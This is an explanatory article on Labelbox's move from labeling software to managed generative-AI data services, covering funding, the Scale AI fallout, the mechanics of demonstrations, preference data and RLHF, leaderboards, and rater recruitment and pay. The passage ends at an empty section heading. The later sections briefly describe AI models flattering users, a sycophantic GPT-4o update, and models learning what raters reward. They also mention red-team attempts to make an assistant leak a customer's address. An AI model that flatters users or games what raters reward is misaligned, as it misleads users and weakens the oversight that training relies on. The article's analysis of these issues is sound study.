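# Labelbox's move from labeling software to generative AI data services, and its "data factory" model

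## How Labelbox moved from labeling software to managed data services

Labelbox is a San Francisco company that sells software and human labor to produce training data for AI models. Manu Sharma, Brian Rieger and Daniel Rasmuson founded it in 2018 as a software business. Around 2023, it also began supplying finished data to companies that build large AI models.

Data labeling means attaching human judgments to data so that a model can learn from them. In the older form of the work, a person draws a box around every car in a photograph, and a model trained on enough of these boxes learns to find cars. The large language models behind chatbots need a different kind of judgment. They first learn from a very large body of general text, then go through post-training, which shapes how they answer and act. For post-training, people write example answers or score and compare the model's answers.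 The biggest buyers of this work are frontier labs such as OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable general AI models.

A data-labeling company can sell software, a workforce or finished data. A customer who buys the software has its own staff label the data. A customer who buys a workforce gets raters, the people who write, rank, score or check the data, but still has to design the task and judge the work. A supplier of finished data recruits the raters, runs the project and delivers a dataset, which is called a managed data service. Labelbox has sold all three, often to different customers at the same time, so its move to managed services changed which one it prioritized.

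### The software years

Sharma encountered the problem in 2017 at Planet Labs, a satellite imaging company whose engineers wanted models that could interpret its images. Most labeling tools then were desktop programs. According to First Round Review's *Labelbox's Path to PMF*, an interview with Sharma, a team had to install the program on every computer and hand out images on a thumb drive. The founders proposed a web application where many people could label the same data with different roles and permissions. Some of the AI specialists they consulted called the idea absurd because they thought each labeling problem was too specific for a general product. Then the technology chief of a medical imaging company tried to hire Rasmuson to improve its in-house labeling tool, and the founders took that as a signal to build the application.

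Labelbox posted a beta version to machine learning forums on Reddit in January 2018. It offered a free plan and a "pro" plan with more data capacity for $100 a month, which rose to $200 within weeks. The publisher Condé Nast got in touch during the second month and signed a contract worth $20,000 a year, and by April Labelbox had $100,000 in annual recurring revenue. It ended 2018 with 37 customers, including the insurer Allstate and the chemicals group Bayer, and was close to $1 million in recurring revenue by the end of March 2019. These figures come from a founder and were published by First Round, which invested in Labelbox's first funding round, but they are modest enough to be believable.

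Labelbox argued that building such a tool in-house was a waste. *A pickaxe for the AI gold rush, Labelbox sells training data software*, hosted on the site of Kleiner Perkins, which led the same $3.9 million round in July 2018, said a homemade system took six months and as much as a million dollars to build. In a later sales deck, Labelbox claimed that every dollar a customer spent on its software saved five dollars of labeling. The evidence, one unnamed customer's budget between late 2019 and mid-2021, is thin, but the claim shows the company's place in the market. Labelbox sold software that reduced labor costs, and most of the money customers spent on labor went to somebody else.

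Labelbox raised $10 million in June 2019, $25 million in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), $40 million in February 2021, and $110 million in a Series D led by SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 in January 2022. Announcing the Series D, Labelbox (2022) put its total funding at $189 million and described itself as a "training data platform" for enterprises. The software supported a repeated cycle of labeling data, training a model, finding the examples on which the model did badly, correcting or adding labels, and training again. Labelbox named customers including the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and the biotechnology company Genentech. The announcement mentioned labeling labor in only one sentence, as a service to help customers get started on the platform.

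### Raters from outside firms

In December 2018, Labelbox added an "Outsource" tab to paid accounts, which let customers share a project with an outsourcing firm (Labelbox, 2018). Customers contacted one of the firms Labelbox had picked, or asked its support staff to suggest one, and got an identification code for the firm. Entering the code in the tab gave the firm's raters access to the project. Labelbox provided only the recommendation and the software. The firms supplied the raters, and Labelbox put their combined workforce at over 5,000 people.

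Boost, Labelbox's own brand for labeling services, dates from 2020, according to First Round Review, which calls it a marketplace. Labelbox now sold the services itself, but employees of outsourcing vendors still did the labeling, according to its documentation page *Boost Workforce*, which describes security reviews of those vendors. Boost came to include three services with confusingly similar names.

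| Service | Who could buy it | What the customer got | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost Workforce | Annual subscribers, such as those on Enterprise plans, through the sales team | Raters, including medical experts, speakers of various languages and other certified specialists | Boost as a whole: 2020. Under this name: by May 2024 |
| Boost Express | Starter accounts and other paid self-serve subscriptions, through the app | A labeling team for image and language tasks | Unknown; it began as a beta |
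| Boost AI | Customers who wanted help with the whole project | Planning, task design, performance targets and help choosing a model, with labeling by Boost Workforce | By May 2024 |

The dates in the table are uncertain. Labelbox did not date its descriptions of the three services, so the 2020 launch date can safely be applied only to the Boost brand, and the May 2024 entries come from a product post that mentions two of the services by name. Boost Express was for customers who needed labels quickly, and during the beta Labelbox promised a preliminary batch as early as the next business day. Boost AI was the closest to a managed data service, since Labelbox offered to design the task and set measurable targets as well as find the raters. Customers could instead use their own raters, adding them to the account as members and limiting each to particular projects.

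Labelbox already had experience selling labor before generative AI arrived, but it had less experience recruiting raters itself. Its customers were mostly enterprises training narrow models on their own images and documents.

### The turn to generative AI

The first small signs of the move appeared on Labelbox's blog. Plushcap, a site that catalogs company blog posts, lists a Labelbox article on fine-tuning language models from 20 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and one on an expanded partnership with Google Cloud from 14 March 2023.

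On 12 September 2023, Labelbox (2023) announced tools for adapting and testing large language models. They covered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people are likely to rate highly; a variant that uses an AI model's judgments; and red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Labelbox also integrated the tools with Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for building AI applications. The intended buyer was still an enterprise. The announcement's main example was a company with a chatbot that answers questions about its products. The company's staff would review old chat logs, judge the model's answers for tone and accuracy, and build a dataset to improve it. Customers without suitable experts could use labeling services that partnered with Labelbox. Labelbox advertised these partners' experience with frontier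 labs rather than its own, saying they had already delivered projects for "leading frontier model developers".

On 16 October, Labelbox introduced an editor for writing prompts and responses, which its *Unlock the power of AI* (2023) listed among improvements to image labeling and search. In early 2024 it added a "human preference editor" for comparing model answers, which appears in *Product spotlight* (2024), a 3 May post covering the first quarter.

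The same post also covers a bigger step than the features. Labelbox and Google Cloud had begun to offer Vertex AI customers human evaluation of language models as a fully managed service, announced by Labelbox on 9 April. A customer started a job, chose the criteria and received finished data that skilled evaluators had produced and somebody had reviewed. The customer did not have to supply raters or learn the labeling software. A similar arrangement with LangChain, which makes developer tools for language model applications, followed eight days later. A chat tool for data that mixes text with images and other media followed on 18 June.

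On 24 July 2024, Labelbox described the change publicly in its *Product spotlight* (2024) for the second quarter, saying it had been "quietly building and powering GenAI labeling during the last few quarters". That suggests a start around the end of 2023, close to the October editor. Labelbox said existing high-quality data had "essentially all been used", so AI labs needed human experts to make new datasets. It offered expanded labeling services through Alignerr, its network of subject experts, and aimed to return trial data within 24 hours and production data in five days. The Series D announcement had presented the platform first, but the spotlight led with the service and described the platform as the software that "powers our tech-enabled services".

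Sharma was more direct in a newsletter interview from about the same time, Cerebral Valley's *Labelbox is AI's high-quality data factory*. He called frontier labs "our current focus" and said they typically bought a fully managed service, in which a lab's data operations team starts a campaign and Labelbox delivers the labels, which then go to the researchers. Companies that bought the software had their own engineers, labeling managers and raters using it daily. His example of a mainstream enterprise customer was John Deere, whose tractors recognize weeds and spray only those. For generative AI, he claimed that most of the consumer apps people use probably rely on models trained with data "powered by Labelbox". That claim rests on his word, since Google Cloud was the only generative AI customer he could name.

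Labelbox still sells its software. Its *Plans and pricing* lists self-serve options, including a free one for individuals and small teams. But the Enterprise plan now lists fully managed human data services first and platform access further down.

### Sharma's explanation

Sharma and Bornstein (2025) discussed the change in *AI's Unsung Hero*, an episode of a podcast run by a16z, where Matt Bornstein is a partner. According to Sharma, Labelbox had grown by selling to companies that trained their own models, and it took "some time" to see that many of them were going to stop. They had begun "renting AI intelligence", meaning that they paid for access to somebody else's general model and adapted it to their needs, which left them with much less labeling to do. Labelbox then noticed that the labeling had moved to the labs and the largest cloud companies, which were spending billions of dollars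 on models and datasets. Sharma said Labelbox "really ought to" make something for them.

The dated record fits this fairly well. The September 2023 product was for enterprises adapting rented models, which is his first step, and Labelbox declared the labs its focus only in mid-2024. The limited revenue data also fits. GetLatka's *Labelbox revenue & funding*, a database of software company finances, lists $20 million for 2022, credited to Forbes, and its own estimate of $22.2 million for December 2023. That would be slow growth for a business that had just raised $110 million. This is weak evidence, though, because the second figure is a guess and the same database lists only one funding round for Labelbox.

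Sharma also said the change was hard because Labelbox had a "hardcore software-tools mindset", and its sales, engineering and design teams all worked as they would in a software company. He said the hardest part was deciding to try. The economics, which he did not discuss, also make the change difficult. A software company can add a customer at little extra cost, but a managed data service has to find and pay people for each new order and take responsibility for their work.

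Both men in the interview had an interest in presenting Labelbox as a company that reads the market correctly and adapts, because a16z led its Series B and has invested again since. Sharma's admission that the company was slow to do so is therefore more persuasive.

### The Scale AI deal and the revenue forecast

Two weeks before that podcast, Labelbox's best-known competitor, Scale AI, had lost much of its standing with the labs. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which was founded in 2016, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, about double its earlier valuation, and alarmed its other customers. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Sri Lankan outlet's reprint of a Reuters exclusive, gives the details, mostly from unnamed sources. Labs often give data suppliers proprietary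 data and unreleased products for raters to work on, so Scale's customers feared that Meta, a direct rival, could learn what they were researching.

Scale had taken in $870 million in 2024, about $150 million of it from Google, and Google had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Google now planned to leave Scale and talked to several of its rivals within the week. Microsoft was also pulling back, and Elon Musk's xAI wanted to. The sources expected that Google could move quickly because of how such contracts work.

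OpenAI, by contrast, had been winding down its work with Scale before the Meta deal, Metz (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lab needed more expertise than Scale could offer, for models that reason through problems or carry out tasks with little supervision. This matters for Labelbox because any independent supplier could suit a lab worried about Meta, but a lab that wanted expertise would choose the supplier with the best experts. The newer supplier that Metz named as a beneficiary was Mercor, a former recruiting company.

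Sharma told Reuters that Labelbox would "probably generate hundreds of millions of new revenue" by the end of 2025 from customers leaving Scale. This was a bold forecast. It implied at least $200 million in half a year, which is as much as Google had planned to spend with Scale in the full year. Turing, Handshake and Mercor were competing for the same contracts, and Handshake's chief executive said demand had tripled overnight. GetLatka's latest figure for Labelbox's annual revenue, taken from LinkedIn, is $50 million in November 2024. If that is roughly right, Sharma was predicting that customers leaving Scale would bring in several times Labelbox's existing sales.

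Whether it did is unknown, since no figure for Labelbox's 2025 revenue is public. The closest public evidence came sixteen months later, when Labelbox (2026) announced a further funding round of more than $100 million and said that it had become profitable in 2026 and was growing more than fivefold year over year. The announcement did not specify what had grown fivefold and gave no audited revenue or profit, according to a report by the outlet DevCuration that is reproduced in *Labelbox*, a company profile on the job site Simplify.

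If the fivefold figure refers to full-year revenue and the forecast came true, Labelbox made at least $200 million in 2025 and would be heading for more than $1 billion in 2026. Yet the new investors valued the company at $1.25 billion before their investment, which would be a strangely low price for a profitable business of that size and growth. It seems more likely that 2025 revenue fell short of the forecast, or that the fivefold figure refers to something else. It might compare a few months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, before the Meta deal. Starting from a yearly pace of $50 million, that would put Labelbox at about $250 million a year in 2026, which matches the "hundreds of millions" Sharma predicted but comes later than he forecast.

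## The data it makes for AI developers: demonstrations, preferences and evaluations

A developer that orders a managed data service from Labelbox usually wants answers for a model to imitate, records of which answers people prefer, or a measurement of how good a model is. Labelbox's *How to generate data for model comparison and RLHF* uses a shopping assistant to explain part of this work, and the same example can illustrate the rest. Suppose a customer tells the assistant, "I have $200 and a dog that sheds. Which vacuum cleaner should I buy?"

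### Demonstrations

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the rater sees that message and writes the answer the assistant should give. The answer might name one vacuum under $200, explain how it handles dog hair and mention what a more expensive one would add. The prompt and answer together form one record, often called a demonstration. A project can also ask raters to write only the prompts, or both the prompts and the answers, according to Labelbox's *Prompt and response generation*. Developers can run their models on prompts that have no answers.

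In Labelbox's "open rewrite" task, the rater corrects an existing answer, and the corrected version becomes the demonstration. If the assistant had recommended a $600 vacuum, for example, the rater would fix that answer. Labelbox defines the task loosely, as elaborating on a premise to improve a model's response, so it probably covers several jobs.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Red Hat explains that SFT trains the model to predict the tokens of the example conversations. For each token the rater wrote, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the loss, but only 0.69 after training raises its probability to 0.5. Over many examples, training makes the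 rater's answer and others like it more likely.

A model trained on demonstrations learns their mistakes as well as their good advice. If a rater recommends a discontinued vacuum, the assistant learns to recommend it too, which is one reason developers pay for experts. A demonstration also doesn't show how much worse a different answer would have been.

Labelbox sells some ready-made demonstrations. Its *Off-the-shelf data for supervised fine-tuning* advertises "Super Stumpers", datasets that Labelbox says no leading model can currently solve. That claim will not stay true for long, because customers buy the datasets to train models to solve them.

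### Preferences

Recognizing a good answer can be easier than writing one. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most people could pick the better poem faster than they could write one themselves.

In Labelbox's preference editor, the rater reads the customer's message and two possible answers, chooses A, B or a tie, and types a reason. The data also includes the model and settings used to produce each answer. Sometimes a choice is already filled in, as in Labelbox's tutorial, which preselects Response B as a computer-generated suggestion for the rater to confirm or change. Such defaults save time on tasks like drawing a box around a car, but when the task is to record a person's preference, they risk recording the computer's choice instead.

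A larger editor handles whole conversations with up to ten models at once, in text, images, video, audio and PDFs, according to Labelbox's *Multimodal chat evaluation*. In live mode the rater types a message and the models reply, while in offline mode the rater judges an imported conversation. In a live turn, the rater usually judges the prompt, then each reply, then picks or ranks the replies before sending the next message, according to Labelbox's *Reinventing AI evaluation* (2025). Raters can also check facts or mark each step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Ranking ten replies produces 45 pairwise comparisons, though they all come from one person judging replies to one prompt.

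To learn from these choices, a developer can train a reward model, which gives every answer a number. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Suppose answer A recommends a $180 vacuum and gets a reward of 1.2, while answer B recommends a $600 one and gets 0.4. The rewards differ by 0.8, so the reward model predicts a 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%, chance that a rater prefers A. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Training changes the rewards to reduce this loss, and less expected choices lead to larger changes. The gradient on each reward, which determines the size of the change, has a magnitude of 0.69 if the rater chose B and 0.31 if the rater chose A.

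| Reward of A minus reward of B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. As *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, a model therefore learns from comparisons how to rank two answers, but not what makes an answer good in absolute terms. One vacuum recommendation wins even if both are terrible. The basic formula also ignores the reason the rater typed and can't represent ties, which the developer must drop or split.

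RLHF then uses the reward model in place of the raters. The assistant answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to one. If the assistant used to give A and B equally often and β is 0.2, the odds of A over B become e^4, or about 55 to 1. Only 69% of raters prefer A, but the assistant now gives it 98% of the time when it gives either answer, which is helpful if the majority is right about the vacuum.

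Labelbox's *Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)* also offers data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Evaluations

Developers can also use the same comparisons to evaluate models instead of training them. If raters compare two versions of the shopping assistant on several hundred messages, the developer can release the version that wins more often. In a tutorial on customer support, Labelbox suggests training several models on labeled conversations, then having raters talk to all of them at once in the chat editor to find the best.

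In *Measure what matters*, Labelbox offers fixed benchmarks, expert scoring and "arena style" contests, in which raters vote between models' answers, and promises results within 48 hours. Arena votes produce Elo ratings, a system from chess. Elo uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, so the same arithmetic can produce a leaderboard, which rates each model, and a reward model, which rates each answer.

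Labelbox runs its own public leaderboards. For image generation, its raters are US-based Alignerrs, both generalists and artists, and three of them judge each task under standard instructions, according to Labelbox's *Image generation*. In Labelbox's published sample results, GPT Image 1 had the highest Elo rating, 1069, and GPT 4.1 was second at 1040. On the usual chess scale, a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of direct contests. But GPT 4.1 came first slightly more often, in 60.14% of its comparisons against 59.31%, and had the better average rank, 1.40 against 1.41. These average ranks are what the percentages would give in two-way contests, so they add no evidence. Labelbox did not give the number of votes for the sample, so the order of the top two is weak evidence of which model is better.

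Labelbox presented its leaderboards as an improvement on two competitors. It criticized the public Chatbot Arena for relying on non-experts, who may favor engaging answers, and for commercial ties that might compromise its impartiality. It criticized Scale AI's leaderboards for infrequent updates. The complaints about commercial ties and infrequent updates are reasonable, but they also apply to Labelbox. It sells data to the labs whose models it ranks. It dates its image, video and speech leaderboards to June 2025, and it updated only two of its ten leaderboards in 2026.

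A single record should not serve as both training data and a test. Once the assistant has trained on the vacuum comparison, a good answer to that message may show only that it remembers the example. Meta's Grounded Integration Measure (GIM), a test of practical reasoning, guards against this by keeping 205 of its 820 problems private and publishing the other 615 (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026). A model that has trained on the published problems should do suspiciously better on them than on the private ones. No model did in the first results, when all 820 problems were still private, which gives Meta a baseline for catching later leaks. Replacing a problem takes about 11 hours of work.

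*GIM* also provides rare outside confirmation of Labelbox's work, although the two companies describe that work differently. *GIM* thanks Labelbox for "annotation support" in its acknowledgments. Labelbox's customer story says the company "produced the data foundation" of 820 problems, but its article *When benchmarks saturate, what comes next?* says only that its team "helped contribute" to the annotation. The second description is more believable because Patel and colleagues credit two other teams with 50 problems each.

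Even with separate records, a shared taste among raters can distort the results if the same kind of rater supplies both the training comparisons and the test votes. A liking for long answers, for example, will improve the model's score without improving its advice. Labelbox advertises its combined service as "Same factory, different output", with shared expertise and one pipeline. That sharing is a drawback for a developer worried about rater bias, who would be safer using a second supplier for the test.

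In red teaming, a rater might try to get the shopping assistant to reveal another customer's address, and record the messages that worked. The developer can use some of these messages as tests and pair others with safe answers for training. Labelbox promises in *Responsible AI with safety and red teaming* to redo unsatisfactory data for free. Human attackers may be worth the cost, because Shahriar Golchin's February 2026 study, summarized by Labelbox, found that two standard safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely on obvious trigger words, and that models appear far less safe when those words are removed.

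### The customer cases

Labelbox also publishes accounts of its work for individual customers. The following cases are all the supplier's own, and none names the customer.

Labelbox's *RLHF preference signal for a text-to-image reward model* describes how the maker of an app for generating images, posters and logos bought comparisons between images from the same model to train a reward model. The company also tested its models against competitors every week and ordered more data where its models did worst. Labelbox says in one place that the work doubled the speed of producing preference data and in another that the speed increased by "over 50%". Both may be loose descriptions of halving the time. Labelbox doesn't give the size of the dataset or any measure of whether the images improved.

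For the multimodal science project described in Labelbox's *Hardening an LLM's STEM reasoning with expert multimodal signal*, 150 experts with advanced degrees wrote original questions with images on school science, then wrote the correct answers. A question counted only if the lab's model got it wrong several times. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but it makes progress hard to measure, because a model that answers somewhat unpredictably will get some of those questions right on a later attempt even with no new training. Labelbox says the dataset "significantly improved" the model on complex science questions but gives no figure. Its earlier account, *The power of human expertise* (2025), describes experts rating the model's answers to image questions and does not mention them writing new questions, so the two accounts may cover different parts of the job.

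For an audio startup, people with backgrounds in theater and voice acting marked stretches of speech to the millisecond and labeled emotions or styles such as sarcasm and whining. According to Labelbox's *Expert-graded audio signal for emotion and speech-style models*, they then described each stretch as a command for reproducing it. The result resembles a demonstration because it pairs an instruction with a performance. The account gives no numerical results.

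In Labelbox's *Expert preference signal for a financial-reasoning frontier model*, finance experts scored aspects of a model's arguments from 1 to 5, including how probable and feasible its hypotheses were. Labelbox calls this preference ranking, but scoring one answer is different from choosing between two, and a developer would need a different formula to train on the scores.

The biggest number, hundreds of thousands of labels in three months, comes from Labelbox's *Enabling a safe launch for a frontier text-to-image model*, about a frontier lab preparing to launch an image generator. Many of the labels marked images as safe or unsafe. The lab managed more than ten outside workforces through Labelbox, so this case is at least as much an example of the software business as of managed data.

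The cases are good evidence of what developers order, but they give little evidence that the data improved models, because none compares a model before and after using it. A Google testimonial on Labelbox's RLHF page reports a "2X increase in data quality compared to other vendors" over two months but doesn't define quality.

### What a preference can establish

Even careful comparisons depend on assumptions about the people making them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three: that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the raters' answers gives the right result when they disagree. For example, someone who has spent years cleaning up after dogs probably has a firm view on a vacuum cleaner, but a rater comparing two nearly identical paragraphs about suction may have no preference and still have to choose one. If the data records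 only the choice, developers can't tell whether it reflected a real preference.

The third assumption has attracted the most criticism. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that disagreement often comes from ambiguous questions or different values, not only from error. For example, one customer may want a single recommendation and another a table of options, without either being mistaken. But if 69 out of 100 raters choose A, Bradley–Terry fits a gap of 0.8, the same as if every rater had the same mild preference for A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this as disagreement shrinking the gap instead of appearing as uncertainty. Its alternative reward model estimates the spread of opinion as well as the average, and it beat the other methods tested on four datasets with divided preferences. A developer who wants to measure that spread needs its supplier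 to report how the raters split, not just the majority verdict.

Raters can also agree for bad reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rating longer answers as more helpful among the common errors in preference data. Raters' preference for flattery is more troubling. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that raters in a dataset from Anthropic tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes that work and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

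RLHF can enlarge a small bias of this kind. Suppose the customer insists that more watts always mean better suction, and 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees. The reward for agreeing is then only 0.2 higher than for disagreeing. With β at 0.2 as before, training would still raise the assistant's rate of agreement from 50% to 73%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how the bias passes from the comparisons to the reward and then to the trained model, and proposes a training change that stops agreement from increasing. This suggests developers can correct for some rater biases, provided they know which ones to look for.

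The best argument for preference data is that developers often have no better way to specify what they want. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful, tactful answer about vacuum cleaners. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for what developers want, so rich that it is difficult to replace. For a shopping assistant, the proxy is also close to the goal, because the right tone and length are the ones customers like. The argument is weaker when customers may like an answer that is wrong, such as one that misstates a vacuum cleaner's wattage. Expert raters help there because they can catch errors that customers would miss.

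Labelbox calls the whole process "alignment", by which it mostly means fitting a model to people's preferences. On its RLHF page, it offers to reduce a model's biases so that the model will "align with your organization's preferences". In AI safety, the word often means that a model reliably has acceptable aims, even in situations nobody tested, which is a more demanding standard. A retailer might prefer an assistant that pushes expensive warranties on people who don't need them, and training could align the assistant perfectly with that preference. Labelbox conflates the two meanings in its preference tutorial, where it promises "safe and ethical alignment" from human comparisons. Comparisons can make a model's answers safer in the cases raters see, but they can't distinguish a model that aims to help customers from one that has learned what raters reward if both give the same answers.

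## How a data order is staffed, produced and checked

Suppose the maker of the shopping assistant uses the managed service to order 10,000 comparisons between pairs of answers about household appliances. Labelbox's accounts of how it handles such an order date mostly from 2024 and 2025. By November 2026, Labelbox was presenting itself to labs mainly as a builder of RL environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks and a grader assesses the results. An order for an RL environment may run differently.

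### From request to finished data

The buyer sends a request through the platform or contacts Labelbox with the details. Labelbox then designs the workflow and quality controls and writes the training instructions, according to its *Labeling services*. The buyer mainly has to decide what counts as a good answer, such as whether a rater should mark down a vacuum cleaner that costs $20 more than the customer's budget. Labelbox can draft such rules, but *Inside the data factory* (2024), its post on its methods, acknowledges that generative AI tasks often have no single right answer and calls the developer "the ultimate judge".

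Raters then label a small trial batch to calibrate the project, and the buyer checks whether their choices match its own. A mismatch can mean a rater was careless or the instructions were unclear. If half the raters ignore the customer's budget, for example, the instructions probably need a rule about it. Training and new trial rounds continue until the work reaches a quality threshold, which the buyer has to set. The buyer also has to decide when to launch.

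Labelbox gives no figures for how often it meets its targets of 24 hours for trial data and five days for production data, and doesn't specify how much of a 10,000-item order would arrive by the fifth day. *Labeling services* uses the 24 hours for the easier task of matching the buyer with a team, and Labelbox elsewhere advertises "24 hour turnarounds" without defining them.

During production, the buyer can follow quality and speed on a dashboard, comment on individual items and send raters feedback. Labelbox's *How to create a quality strategy for your data labeling project* recommends manually reviewing small early batches, then only a percentage of the data once quality is steady. The buyer can still revise the rules, but if it changes the budget rule after 6,000 comparisons, it must pay to redo some of them or accept a dataset labeled under two different rules.

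Labelbox said it produced over 50 million annotations in August 2024 with over 200,000 hours of human work. That averages about 14 seconds of work per annotation, far too little for an expert to write a careful answer. Most of the annotations must have been quick judgments, several small labels on one item, or labels that software helped to make.

### Recruiting and screening

Most of the raters for generative AI work come from Alignerr, Labelbox's expert network. *Inside the data factory* describes screening applicants by degrees and work experience, then by tests of reasoning and subject knowledge, and then by a technical interview. According to Labelbox's *Alignerr Connect*, an AI interviewer called Zara does part of the interviewing in many languages and adapts its questions to the applicant's background. Labelbox says it accepts 3% of applicants.

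The 3% acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with the network's reported size. *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (Labelbox, 2025) described a network of "millions of domain experts" in more than 70 countries, and seven months later Labelbox claimed "over 1 million". At a 3% acceptance rate, even one million members would require about 33 million applicants. The network figure probably includes everyone who signed up, while the 3% refers to people who passed the full screening.

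Few of them can be working at any one time. Labelbox advertises "hundreds of thousands of hours" of data a month. Even 900,000 hours a month would occupy only about 21,000 people working ten hours a week, or 2% of a million.

According to the 2025 report, 47% of raters have a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 33% have a master's and 11% have a doctorate. That adds up to 91% with at least a bachelor's degree, but Labelbox puts the total at 80%, apparently because it left out the doctorates. The network is also open to generalists. A 2026 advertisement, Alignerr's *AI Training Specialist*, required no technical or AI experience, and another, on the Argentine university site Punto Convergente, advertised a 10- to 15-minute application process. A buyer who needs experts should therefore specify their qualifications rather than rely on the network's reputation.

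On 10 February 2026, Labelbox (2026) announced that it had bought Upcraft, a company founded in 2021 to automate sales with AI agents. Upcraft's co-founder Greg Caplan took charge of growing Labelbox's expert network. Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Labelbox Acquires Agentic Sales Automation Startup Upcraft To Scale Alignerr Expert Network* that the agents are meant to contact experts, check their qualifications and keep them engaged, and that Labelbox did not disclose the price. Labelbox already had a million people in its network, so the purchase suggests that it was short of particular specialists or that too many of its members had stopped responding.

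Buyers can also hire raters directly. In November 2024, Labelbox launched Alignerr Connect for companies that already run their own labeling operation and need staff for it (Labelbox, 2024). The buyer searches profiles, selects people and sends a request, and Labelbox's team follows up. Public examples in Labelbox's *Alignerr Connect Trainers* identify people by initials.

| | Managed service | Alignerr Connect |
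|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the raters | Labelbox | The buyer |
| Who runs the work each day | Labelbox's project managers | The buyer |
| Where the work happens | Labelbox's platform | The buyer's own tools and processes |
| What the buyer can learn about a rater | Performance under a masked identity | Degrees, languages, interview transcripts, test scores and how often past work needed correction |

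The image-generation company Ideogram used Alignerr Connect to hire raters, screening them by its own criteria. In its launch post, Labelbox credited the product with helping Ideogram reach first place for overall preference on Labelbox's own image leaderboard. Labelbox did not compare this with Ideogram's results before the hiring in the post, so the ranking is weak evidence that the raters improved its results.

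### Pay and working conditions

Labelbox's 2025 report put raters' pay at $35 to more than $125 an hour, with an average of $50 to $75. Those rates are believable, since the *AI Training Specialist* advertisement offered $40 to $120, and AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* found a median of $50 across 49 platforms on 5 December 2026.

The annual figures are more misleading, because Labelbox converts $50 an hour into $100,000 a year by assuming 2,000 hours of paid work. *Alignerr Review*, a post on the personal finance blog Real Ways to Earn Money Online, lists irregular work among the most common complaints about Alignerr, with plenty of tasks one week and none the next. Someone who gets ten hours a week for half the year at $50 an hour earns $13,000.

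Labelbox also predicted in July 2025 that pay for elite raters would reach $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months. Some specialists earn that much. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found Surge AI, a competitor, advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine or finance in December 2026, while another platform offered $24 in the same category. But the top rates are a poor guide to what most raters earn.

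The most detailed account of working conditions comes from outside Alignerr. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an article for WIRED and the Economic Hardship Reporting Project, the screenwriter Fowler (2026) describes 20 contracts in eight months on five platforms. She did 20 hours of unpaid tests before getting the first contract. It was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week, but she got ten hours a week for two weeks before it ended without notice. She found that experts' pay had often fallen from $150 an hour in early 2025 to $50 an hour a year later. Fowler doesn't name Alignerr among her platforms, although she mentions an AI interviewer called Zara without saying who ran it.

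*I Work in Hollywood* describes a video project where reviewers graded raters from 1 to 5 but kept changing their minds about details, such as whether to write "red" or "maroon". Scores fell no matter how hard people worked. This is a problem for buyers as well as raters, because buyers can't use low scores to identify bad raters when the rules keep changing.

There is less direct evidence about Alignerr. The job site aitrainer.work, which uses referral links, reported that unpaid assessments and mid-project removals dominated discussion on Alignerr's Reddit forum in May 2026. The complaints resemble Fowler's experience, but forum posts can't show how common the problems are.

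Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Trainer / Tasker Misclassification* invites Alignerr raters to join an investigation into whether companies wrongly treat them as independent contractors and fail to pay for training. The page is an advertisement for clients, and the allegation is untested. The firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* lists lawsuits against Scale AI and Surge AI but none against Labelbox. In California, where Labelbox is based, the law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, including that the worker is free from its control and does work outside its usual business. Labelbox tells buyers that its raters must commit to a minimum number of hours and attend regular feedback sessions. These requirements make a team more dependable but could also make its members look more like employees.

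The *Alignerr* entry from BHRC, a group that monitors companies' human rights records, shows no requests for a response from Alignerr. Labelbox's 2025 report comes closest to a reply. It cites internal surveys in which raters called the work rewarding, but it doesn't publish the results or address unpaid assessments.

### Four ways to check the work

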